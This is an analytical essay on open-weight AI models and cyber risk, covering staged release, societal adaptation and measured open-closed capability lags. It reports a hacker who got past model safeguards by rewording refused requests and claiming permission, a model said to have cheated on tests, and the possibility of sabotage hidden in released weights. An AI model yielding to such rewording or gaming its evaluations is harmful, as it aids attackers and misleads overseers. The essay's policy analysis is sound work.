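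The suspension of Fable 5 in June, which lasted nearly three weeks according to Axios, showed customers of closed models how suddenly they could lose access. No government could have switched off a model they had already downloaded.

Some licences impose conditions that limit users' independence. Companies that sell access to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Many large companies also prefer to pay for a managed service. According to NDTV, their use of open models has reportedly fallen, although nearly six in ten senior executives told the consultancy Capgemini that they planned to increase it.

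These benefits are the least disputed part of the case. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and most customers do not need their model to write exploits. But writing and correcting code, the skill Revolut pays for, is closely related to attacking it.

### Who decides

When Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, it decided who could defend themselves with one of the most advanced hacking tools ever built. In Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab was struck by how much depends on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute sees preventing such concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an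 MIT Technology Review article.

The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will discuss or refuse, and that decision affects public life as more people get their information through models. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let others set different limits. They also warn of monoculture, in which many products depend on one model and fail together. In 2018, for example, the Spectre and Meltdown flaws put computers around the world at risk because so many contained similar processors.

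Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the broadest version of the argument in August 2026. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported that he finds it "inherently problematic" to treat extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving weights away and can undercut rivals that sell access.

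Publishing weights is less certain to spread power widely. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it would reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the effect on competition and market concentration as a key gap in the evidence, and publishing weights could increase concentration or reduce it.

Publishing a model is also a decision that a private company makes for everyone else. If Meta or Moonshot AI releases a dangerous model, the people harmed by its misuse will have had no more say in that decision than the defenders whom Anthropic left out of Glasswing had in theirs. Concern about unaccountable companies therefore supports public oversight of both releasing models and restricting access to them. The Cato Institute would resist this, because it sees open models as protection against government interference with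 access to information.

### If American developers hold back

American companies can keep their own weights private, but others will go on publishing theirs. The security researcher Joshua Saxe starts from this point in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, published on 1 July 2026. He asks readers to imagine that models under China's indirect control run 80 per cent of the AI computation in liberal democracies and execute commands on everyone's servers. He wants American developers to release stronger open-weight models to prevent this.

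A downloaded model does not send data back to its developer, so the danger would have to lie in the weights themselves, for example in harmful behaviour hidden there during training. Saxe thinks this risk "dramatically outweighs" the help that stronger American weights would give attackers. But he cites no case of such sabotage and estimates neither risk, so his conclusion depends heavily on how likely one thinks sabotage is.

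He also expects defenders to gain more from AI in general, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. He argues that skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they want, so AI adds little for them, whereas defenders are losing and have every reason to adopt it. He points out that for several years criminals have had AI tools for deceiving people, but have not transformed their operations.

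This may underestimate the threat from unskilled attackers, who cannot break in today. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Nolan that models like Mythos could make sophisticated attacks much easier for them.

Saxe's reasoning supports wide access to closed models better than it supports publishing weights. He believes attackers avoid relying on closed models because the providers monitor and block them. If so, open weights of the same strength would give attackers the unmonitored tool they lack. Saxe accepts this because open-weight models are only a few months behind anyway, and because he thinks stopping the spread would require the US and China to cooperate in a way they have failed to on other issues. By his reasoning, an American release gives attackers the capability a few months early. Staged release is meant to give defenders those months as a head start, so the disagreement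 is about how much defenders would achieve in that time.

Saxe would rather put the effort into fixing basic weaknesses, such as outdated software, administrator pages that anyone on the internet can reach, and accounts that need only a password.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Supporters of open release object when critics list everything harmful that a model can do without asking what people could do before. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose to assess the marginal risk:

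marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not

Their framework has six steps. The table applies them to AI help in finding software flaws, using the paper's answers from February 2024.

| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups and states would automate the search for flaws |
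| 2. Existing risk | What can they do without open-weight models? | A lot, with free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails |
| 3. Existing defences | What already protects people? | Defenders run the same tools first, reward outsiders who report flaws, and use several layers of protection |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open weights add? | No known case of attackers using them successfully for this; closed providers would also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
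| 5. New defences | How easily can defenders adapt? | They can add language models to fuzzers and use them to watch for attacks |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not greatly change the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps for assessing marginal risk.

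The answer on software flaws would be less reassuring in late 2026, because models can now write working exploits and open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. The assumption in the last step also matters more. When a developer releases a very capable model to everyone at once, attackers get the same tool as defenders, so defenders can no longer count on having a better one.

Anyone can already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so another model of similar ability adds little risk, but the first open-weight model to go well beyond them could add a lot. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the most capable closed models, and suggests lighter measures for those well below that level. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already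 available.

Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Small open models recognised some of the flaws used to showcase Mythos Preview, but this is limited evidence of a low marginal risk. Nolan reported that AISLE, the company that tested the models, had given them the pieces of code it knew contained the flaws. An attacker would first have to find those pieces among millions of lines.

Small marginal risks can also add up. Suppose each release raises the expected harm by 5 per cent over the level after the previous release. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the expected harm is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to the fable of the frog in slowly heating water, and recommends first setting a level of risk that society will tolerate.

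OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about as well as leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. By that comparison, its release added almost nothing to the risk from existing open-weight models. But the best models on the test were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the absolute risk could be high even if the increase was small.

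Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that their framework can settle whether to publish a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Open weights at the level of Mythos

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build fully open language models, addressed the hardest case for open release in April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects, he recalls that people also warned about open weights after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that the alarm passed both times. He thinks critics wrongly assume that the gap between open and closed models is constant, and that they use a specific worry about hacking to condemn all open weights. He expects the best open models to fall further behind overall, and welcomes a delay of 6 to 18 months as a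 good balance between safety and openness.

Lambert also stresses that an attacker needs more than the weights. The model has to work with software that lets it use tools, and it needs a lot of hardware. He guesses that a model like Mythos has about 8 trillion parameters and would need around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $10,000 a day. He warns against treating these figures as fact. If they are roughly right, most amateurs couldn't afford to run the model, but a state or a successful criminal group could afford the roughly $300,000 for a month of use.

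Lambert was less confident about cybersecurity than about earlier alarms. He suspected that a model could learn most of the skills needed for hacking by becoming extremely good at coding, for which there is plenty of public training data. Open models might therefore keep up in hacking even if they fell behind in other areas. He acknowledged that beyond some level of ability, publishing weights could become "morally grey".

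But he thought it untenable to rely on one private company to secure essential infrastructure. Because so few partners were allowed to use Mythos Preview, he argued that open models close to its level would help outsiders judge the danger, and that organisations might adapt them to protect their own software. He opposed a general ban, believing that a country that imposed one would lose its influence over the technology, but he was open to monitoring and perhaps regulating specific capabilities.

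Lambert wanted to know how much of the most important software people could repair during months of private access. By November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source projects were still unpatched. This weakens the case for a long delay, because defenders were slow to use the time. It also makes early publication more dangerous, because attackers with the same model would find most of those flaws still open. Lambert reconsidered his position in October.

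## The case for preparing society instead of containing models

Some researchers expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever any one company decides, so they want most of the effort to go into making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. People can hold this view and still think that publishing the weights of a dangerous model is a mistake.

### Toner and the adaptation buffer

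Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in 2025 in response to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights against theft and building safeguards into models. Toner agreed with much of their diagnosis, including that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thought their plan would fail and would also damage freedom.

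Toner's main reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of performance gets rapidly cheaper. A government that wants to limit who builds the most advanced models therefore has only a few enormous computing clusters to watch. But to stop anyone from getting AI help with hacking a power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which more people can reach each year. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

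Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can get ready. They could teach infrastructure operators about the coming threats, build the newest models' skills into common security software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biology and offers these examples only as a sketch.

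Her position is milder than her title suggests. She values the current delay between private frontier models and open equivalents, and supports limited efforts to lengthen it. She also wants better forecasts, so that the buffer begins earlier. In early 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. She opposes plans to hold a capability back permanently, and suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation would, if pressed, settle for a delay of a year or two.

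Toner limits the argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than humans, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work in that case.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already described what such preparation might involve. It too starts from falling costs. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the harm AI does while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. The equivalent in climate policy is building flood defences, as opposed to cutting emissions.

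In this scheme, a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes initial harm, and further damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed.

One of their examples is a hypothetical attack on critical infrastructure, in which a terrorist group uses an open-weight model to try to break into a regional electricity company.

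- **Avoid:** Governments have agreed to track down and prosecute such groups, which deters some of them. Monitoring may also detect an intruder in the network before the attack begins.
- **Defend:** The company has used AI to find and patch flaws in its own systems. Other companies have told it about recent intrusions, so its staff recognise the group's methods.
- **Remedy:** The group gets through anyway and cuts the power. Hospitals switch to backup generators, engineers restart the grid by a procedure they have practised, and a compensation scheme spreads the losses.

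These measures work in much the same way whichever model the group used, and most would also help against attackers without AI. A simple formula shows how they combine:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

As an illustration, if avoidance, defence and remedy each cut one factor by 30 per cent, the expected harm falls to 0.7³, or about 34 per cent of its original level. But if cheap models triple the number of attempts, the harm returns to roughly where it started. The loss per successful attempt may also rise when several companies fail at once, because they compete for the same repair crews.

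Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. They acknowledge that this can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects, and AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. They therefore recommend staged release, with adaptation as a complement.

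### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because a model usually has no information about how its answer will be used. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employees might collect details from social media, pick out likely victims and ask a model for a persuasive email to each. A marketing department could make the same requests. Only the attacker's own software connects the steps, so a developer must either block many legitimate requests or let the attack through.

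Defenses against phishing work better where the email arrives than in the model that writes it. Filters catch suspicious messages, browsers warn about malicious websites, operating systems limit what an intruder can reach, and trained staff are harder to fool. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate defenses at the point where someone tries to buy the materials.

They also consider nonproliferation brittle. If someone steals a model's weights or discovers a much cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on restriction has little else to protect it. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems and incident reporting, would be useful however AI develops. Others, including the release of open models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. Readers who take that danger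 more seriously than they do can therefore accept most of the programme without accepting open release.

In 2026 the two returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By then Kapoor was also a fellow at Mozilla, which had its own interest in open models. They recall that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds brought down leading websites. Companies responded by improving browsers, operating systems and patching, and by paying outsiders who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and defenders have adopted them.

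This history suggests that things may turn out well eventually, but it is less encouraging about the years in between, which the two authors admit were painful. The older tools are also an imperfect precedent, because a person typically has to turn the failure a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview can write the exploit too.

### The warnings of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, an intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes, issued a joint call to business leaders. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) expects frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and adds that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It asks organisations to do five things:

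1. Disconnect systems that do not need to be exposed.
2. Install patches faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems.
5. Rehearse the response to a breach.

The agencies acknowledged that none of this advice was new. They wanted organisations to act on it sooner and to assume that some attackers would get in.

Four days later, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the call to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. The statement does not say this, and it names no model. It also followed the US government's decision to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, as Computer Weekly pointed out in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, so the US government was trying containment and preparation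 at the same time.

Uren's best evidence is the case of a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS obtained the hacker's working files. His instructions were often vague, and the models worked out which flaws to try and wrote the code. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted he had permission. Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running on his own machine.

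The case shows that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model and that a closed model's safeguards can fail badly, but not that attackers could already get a model like Mythos. Uren himself notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 was weaker than the closed models of its time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep made a similar point in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that summer. GLM-5.2 had just beaten Claude models at spotting one type of flaw in his company's test, but he said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. While that remained true, restricting Mythos still gave defenders some benefit.

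In Dennison's view, such restrictions do nothing about models people have already downloaded. Others quoted by SC Media wanted organisations to plan for break-ins they could not prevent. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio recommended dividing networks so that an intruder who takes over one computer cannot move on to the rest. Illumio sells tools for doing this. The European Union's computer emergency team gave similar advice after the launch of Mythos Preview.

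Warnings may not reach the organisations that most need to change. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which invest too little in security for the danger they face. Even if AI favours defence in principle, it would help them little, because they would not buy the better defence. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Preparing such organisations requires money, staff or legal duties, and the Five Eyes call provided none of these.

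### When the buffer is too short

Preparation needs time just as staged release does. Suppose a defence takes t months to build, attackers get the capability L months after it first appears in a frontier model, and work on the defence starts f months before that first appearance. The defence is ready in time if

t ≤ f + L

If L is six months, which is within the range UK AISI measured for hacking skills, a company that needs three months to disconnect its exposed systems can wait until the capability appears. A defence that takes three years has to start 30 months before that, when nobody can be sure the capability is coming. In this formula, a month of earlier warning gives defenders as much extra time as a month of delay, and it doesn't require anyone to withhold a model. But people who act on forecasts will sometimes prepare for the wrong thing, so they should start early on defences that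 are useful even if the forecast is wrong, such as better disease monitoring.

Preparation is weakest where it would realistically take three years. Vaccines against whole families of viruses require long research, and the Five Eyes agencies single out operational systems with long update cycles. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems go unpatched for months or years even when a patch exists. A six-month restriction would cover only a sixth of a three-year programme, so staged release would not provide enough time either. The case for longer containment is strongest here, if its supporters can show that it would work. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all.

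Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that became known as "Black October" and marked, for him, the point at which AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency responders were strained, but Lambert thought the system seemed to be working, since more people were joining the effort to patch the internet. Disclosures count the flaws people have found and are a poor measure of the damage done, but his reading is still generous, because responders who are already strained have little capacity left for a wave of attacks. Earlier in the year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged efforts at resilience "uneven and largely untested".

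Preparation can also inform the decision to publish a model. Concordia AI and Z.ai, which itself publishes weights, propose in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the acceptable level of capability should depend partly on how well a society can absorb harm. A model that is too dangerous to release now could then become safe to release once a country has strengthened its defences. But published weights reach every country at once, so a developer that applied the rule strictly would have to consider the least prepared places where people might use the model or suffer an attack.

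### The price of containment

Those who favour preparation reply that containment takes effort and achieves only a temporary delay. Kapoor and Narayanan think the delay would last a few months at most. They argue that to extend it, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They compare this with the American attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s, when the government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

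They also argue that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is bad at, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This is candid, but it weakens their case, because if the government cannot organise the defences, telling it to give up restrictions may leave the public with neither. The two authors concede that restricting access might help in the short run.

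Preparing society and containing models need not compete. A developer that limits access to its own model places little burden on the public, and Anthropic combined the limits on Mythos Preview with a programme to find and fix flaws. The two efforts conflict more when governments have to police chips, downloads and foreign customers for years. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) suggests a useful rule for both sides. Anyone who claims that a restriction gains time should first say what protection people can put in place, and by when.

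The other objection to containment is that it concentrates power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts how the first public version of Fable 5 quietly switched users suspected of distillation to a weaker model. AI researchers protested, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The next day the White House imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw both Fable and Mythos. First a company and then a government had changed what customers could use, and the customers had no say in either decision.

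Preparation spreads decisions among many more people than containment does, although some of it is intrusive too. Bernardi and colleagues mention requiring social media users to prove that they are human, and DNA screening subjects legitimate biologists to checks. But these controls apply only to particular activities, and other preparations, such as testing a hospital's backup generators, restrict nobody.

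## How soon comparable models appear without safeguards

Staged release and preparation both depend on the lag, the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it on the same tests. By the end of August 2026, Z.ai had published a model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview on several tests but was well behind on others. Most estimates of the lag fall between three and seven months, depending on the skill and the method.

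### Measuring the lag

To measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models, an evaluator gives it and several older closed models the same tasks, finds the closed model with the most similar results, and counts the months between the two release dates. Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to estimate the lag in general capability, which it put at about three months at first and about four in 2026.

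UK AISI measured hacking skills separately in a July study, using 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

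UK AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

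Together these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed, although the newer figure comes from only two models. The institute also warned that it does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

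The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, one attempt at the network using 100 million tokens (fragments of text) cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for V4-Pro's lower skill.

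The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) draws on item response theory, a statistical technique best known from school and university exams. It estimates a difficulty for every problem and an ability for every model, on a scale where 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of solving a problem by ten:

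odds of solving = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model 400 points better solves it ten times out of eleven. This puts models on one scale even if they were not all given the same tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and UK AISI's results on short tasks agree. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general lag about six months. Epoch AI's shorter figure averages many models, while CAISI assessed only one and included a private coding test on which GLM-5.2 did badly.

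The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together, within a week of its launch on 16 July. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. A model earns marks for each stage of an attack, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 earned 32 per cent of the marks and GLM-5.2 earned 24 per cent. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the flaws, while the most capable closed models, with their outer safeguards switched off, reached it on an average of 20.

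On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It got through the whole network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 per cent and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because the simulation has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

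### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls. Axios reported that selected security partners got access in controlled environments in the meantime. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that as the company scaled up post-training, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai can only have been partly surprised, because it had deliberately given the model security exercises to practise on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the company wanted a model that finds flaws but did not expect it to become so much better at exploiting them.

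In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI has written a risk management framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer. The weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and the model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

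Reports on the model's size and licence conflict, mainly because there are two models. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Z.ai published its weights while still withholding those of the full GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters according to its model card. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* gives 744 billion, but the difference of about 1 per cent doesn't matter in practice.

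Unlike GLM-5.2, the full GLM-5.3 is not released under the MIT licence. According to ilsoftware.it, its licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model and have revenue above a threshold to undergo a security review by Z.ai. The requirement may restrain a cloud provider, but criminals running their own copy have no reason to comply.

Hardware is a greater obstacle for them. The full weights take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum, which is still more than an ordinary personal computer can hold. That size leaves little more than two bits per parameter, and such heavy compression usually makes a model less capable.

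### Tests of the published model

A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. On an internal Anthropic test that requires a model to take control of what a program does next, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 per cent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero.

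These differences are too small to show which model is more capable. The first is 1.5 percentage points (12.2 against 13.7 per cent). If all attempts were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on that gap would be about 4.6 points either way. It is probably larger, because the 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the same 41 flaws. The second test used 100 randomly selected tasks, so 4 per cent means four successes. The results are compatible with equal ability, but also with a moderate lead for Mythos Preview.

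Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a session in which the model found several flaws in a browser and chained them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer that opened a malicious web page. The smaller Flash model built an exploit from two already public flaws, one of them in Chrome. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40.

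The security company Irregular tested longer attacks and found a wider gap. Its 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route, complete steps that depend on one another and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The scenarios were not identical, so the two results are not directly comparable.

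Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The lag for some of these skills could therefore be as long as eight months.

### Level with April, behind August

The Straits Times also reported an estimate by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems in hacking. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview dated from April and was 4.7 months old when Z.ai published the weights, and the leading American developers had newer models by then.

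Z.ai's own table shows how far they had moved. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent in July. The comparison with CAISI's figure is approximate, because Z.ai counts every stage a model reached in any of three runs, which tends to raise a score. (The 54.4 per cent is a share of marks, so it is consistent with complete exploits in only 12 per cent of attempts.)

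| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What it tested | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
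| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Writing exploits | Mythos Preview | 4.7 months |

The lag also differs between stages of an attack. On CyberGym, where a model has to trigger known flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that test there was no lag. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, against 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KIberblick concludes from these scores that GLM-5.3 is first-rate at finding flaws and weaker at turning them into attacks. This mix of abilities is more useful to defenders than to attackers.

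Anthropic and Z.ai both benefit if people believe GLM-5.3 has nearly caught up. Anthropic's case for restricting models is more urgent if rivals are close behind. KrASIA reported that Z.ai's share price rose more than 2,000 per cent between its January listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for approaching the American leaders. The two government institutes sell no models, so their estimates deserve more weight.

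The head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders in writing exploits was therefore mostly over by September, but Astra's head start had just begun, with OpenAI starting its rollout on 3 September. If the lag stays between four and seven months, a comparable open-weight model would appear between early January and early April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a handful of models, and Astra's lead on long attacks looks larger than those of its predecessors.

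### How a follower catches up

The familiar explanation for a short lag is that researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Suppose the leader needs an amount of computing C to reach some level of ability, and the amount needed falls k-fold each year. After t years, a follower needs only C/kᵗ. If it has a tenth of the leader's computing, it catches up when C/kᵗ = C/10, so

t = ln 10 / ln k

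| Yearly fall in the computing needed (k) | Lag of a follower with a tenth of the computing |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Bernardi and colleagues cite a claim that the cost of GPT-3's performance fell tenfold over two years, which corresponds to a k of about 3.2 if cost is a proxy for computing. The observed lag is far shorter than the 25 months in the first row. Efficiency alone would explain a lag of seven months only if k were about 52, and a lag of four months only if k were 1,000. A k of 1,000 is hard to believe, so some of the formula's assumptions must be wrong.

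This calculation assumes that the follower's computing stays the same. If it grows fourfold a year, that growth multiplies with k, and with k = 3 the lag falls to ln 10 / ln 12 years, or 11 months. The follower may also put much more than a tenth of the leader's computing into the model, because a leader with more computing overall may divide it among research, several models and millions of customers. With k = 6, a lag of four months would mean that the follower used about 55 per cent as much computing as the leader had.

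The formula also assumes that the follower trains every model from scratch, but Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to the model card, every gain came from post-training. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent in the two months between the models' announcements.

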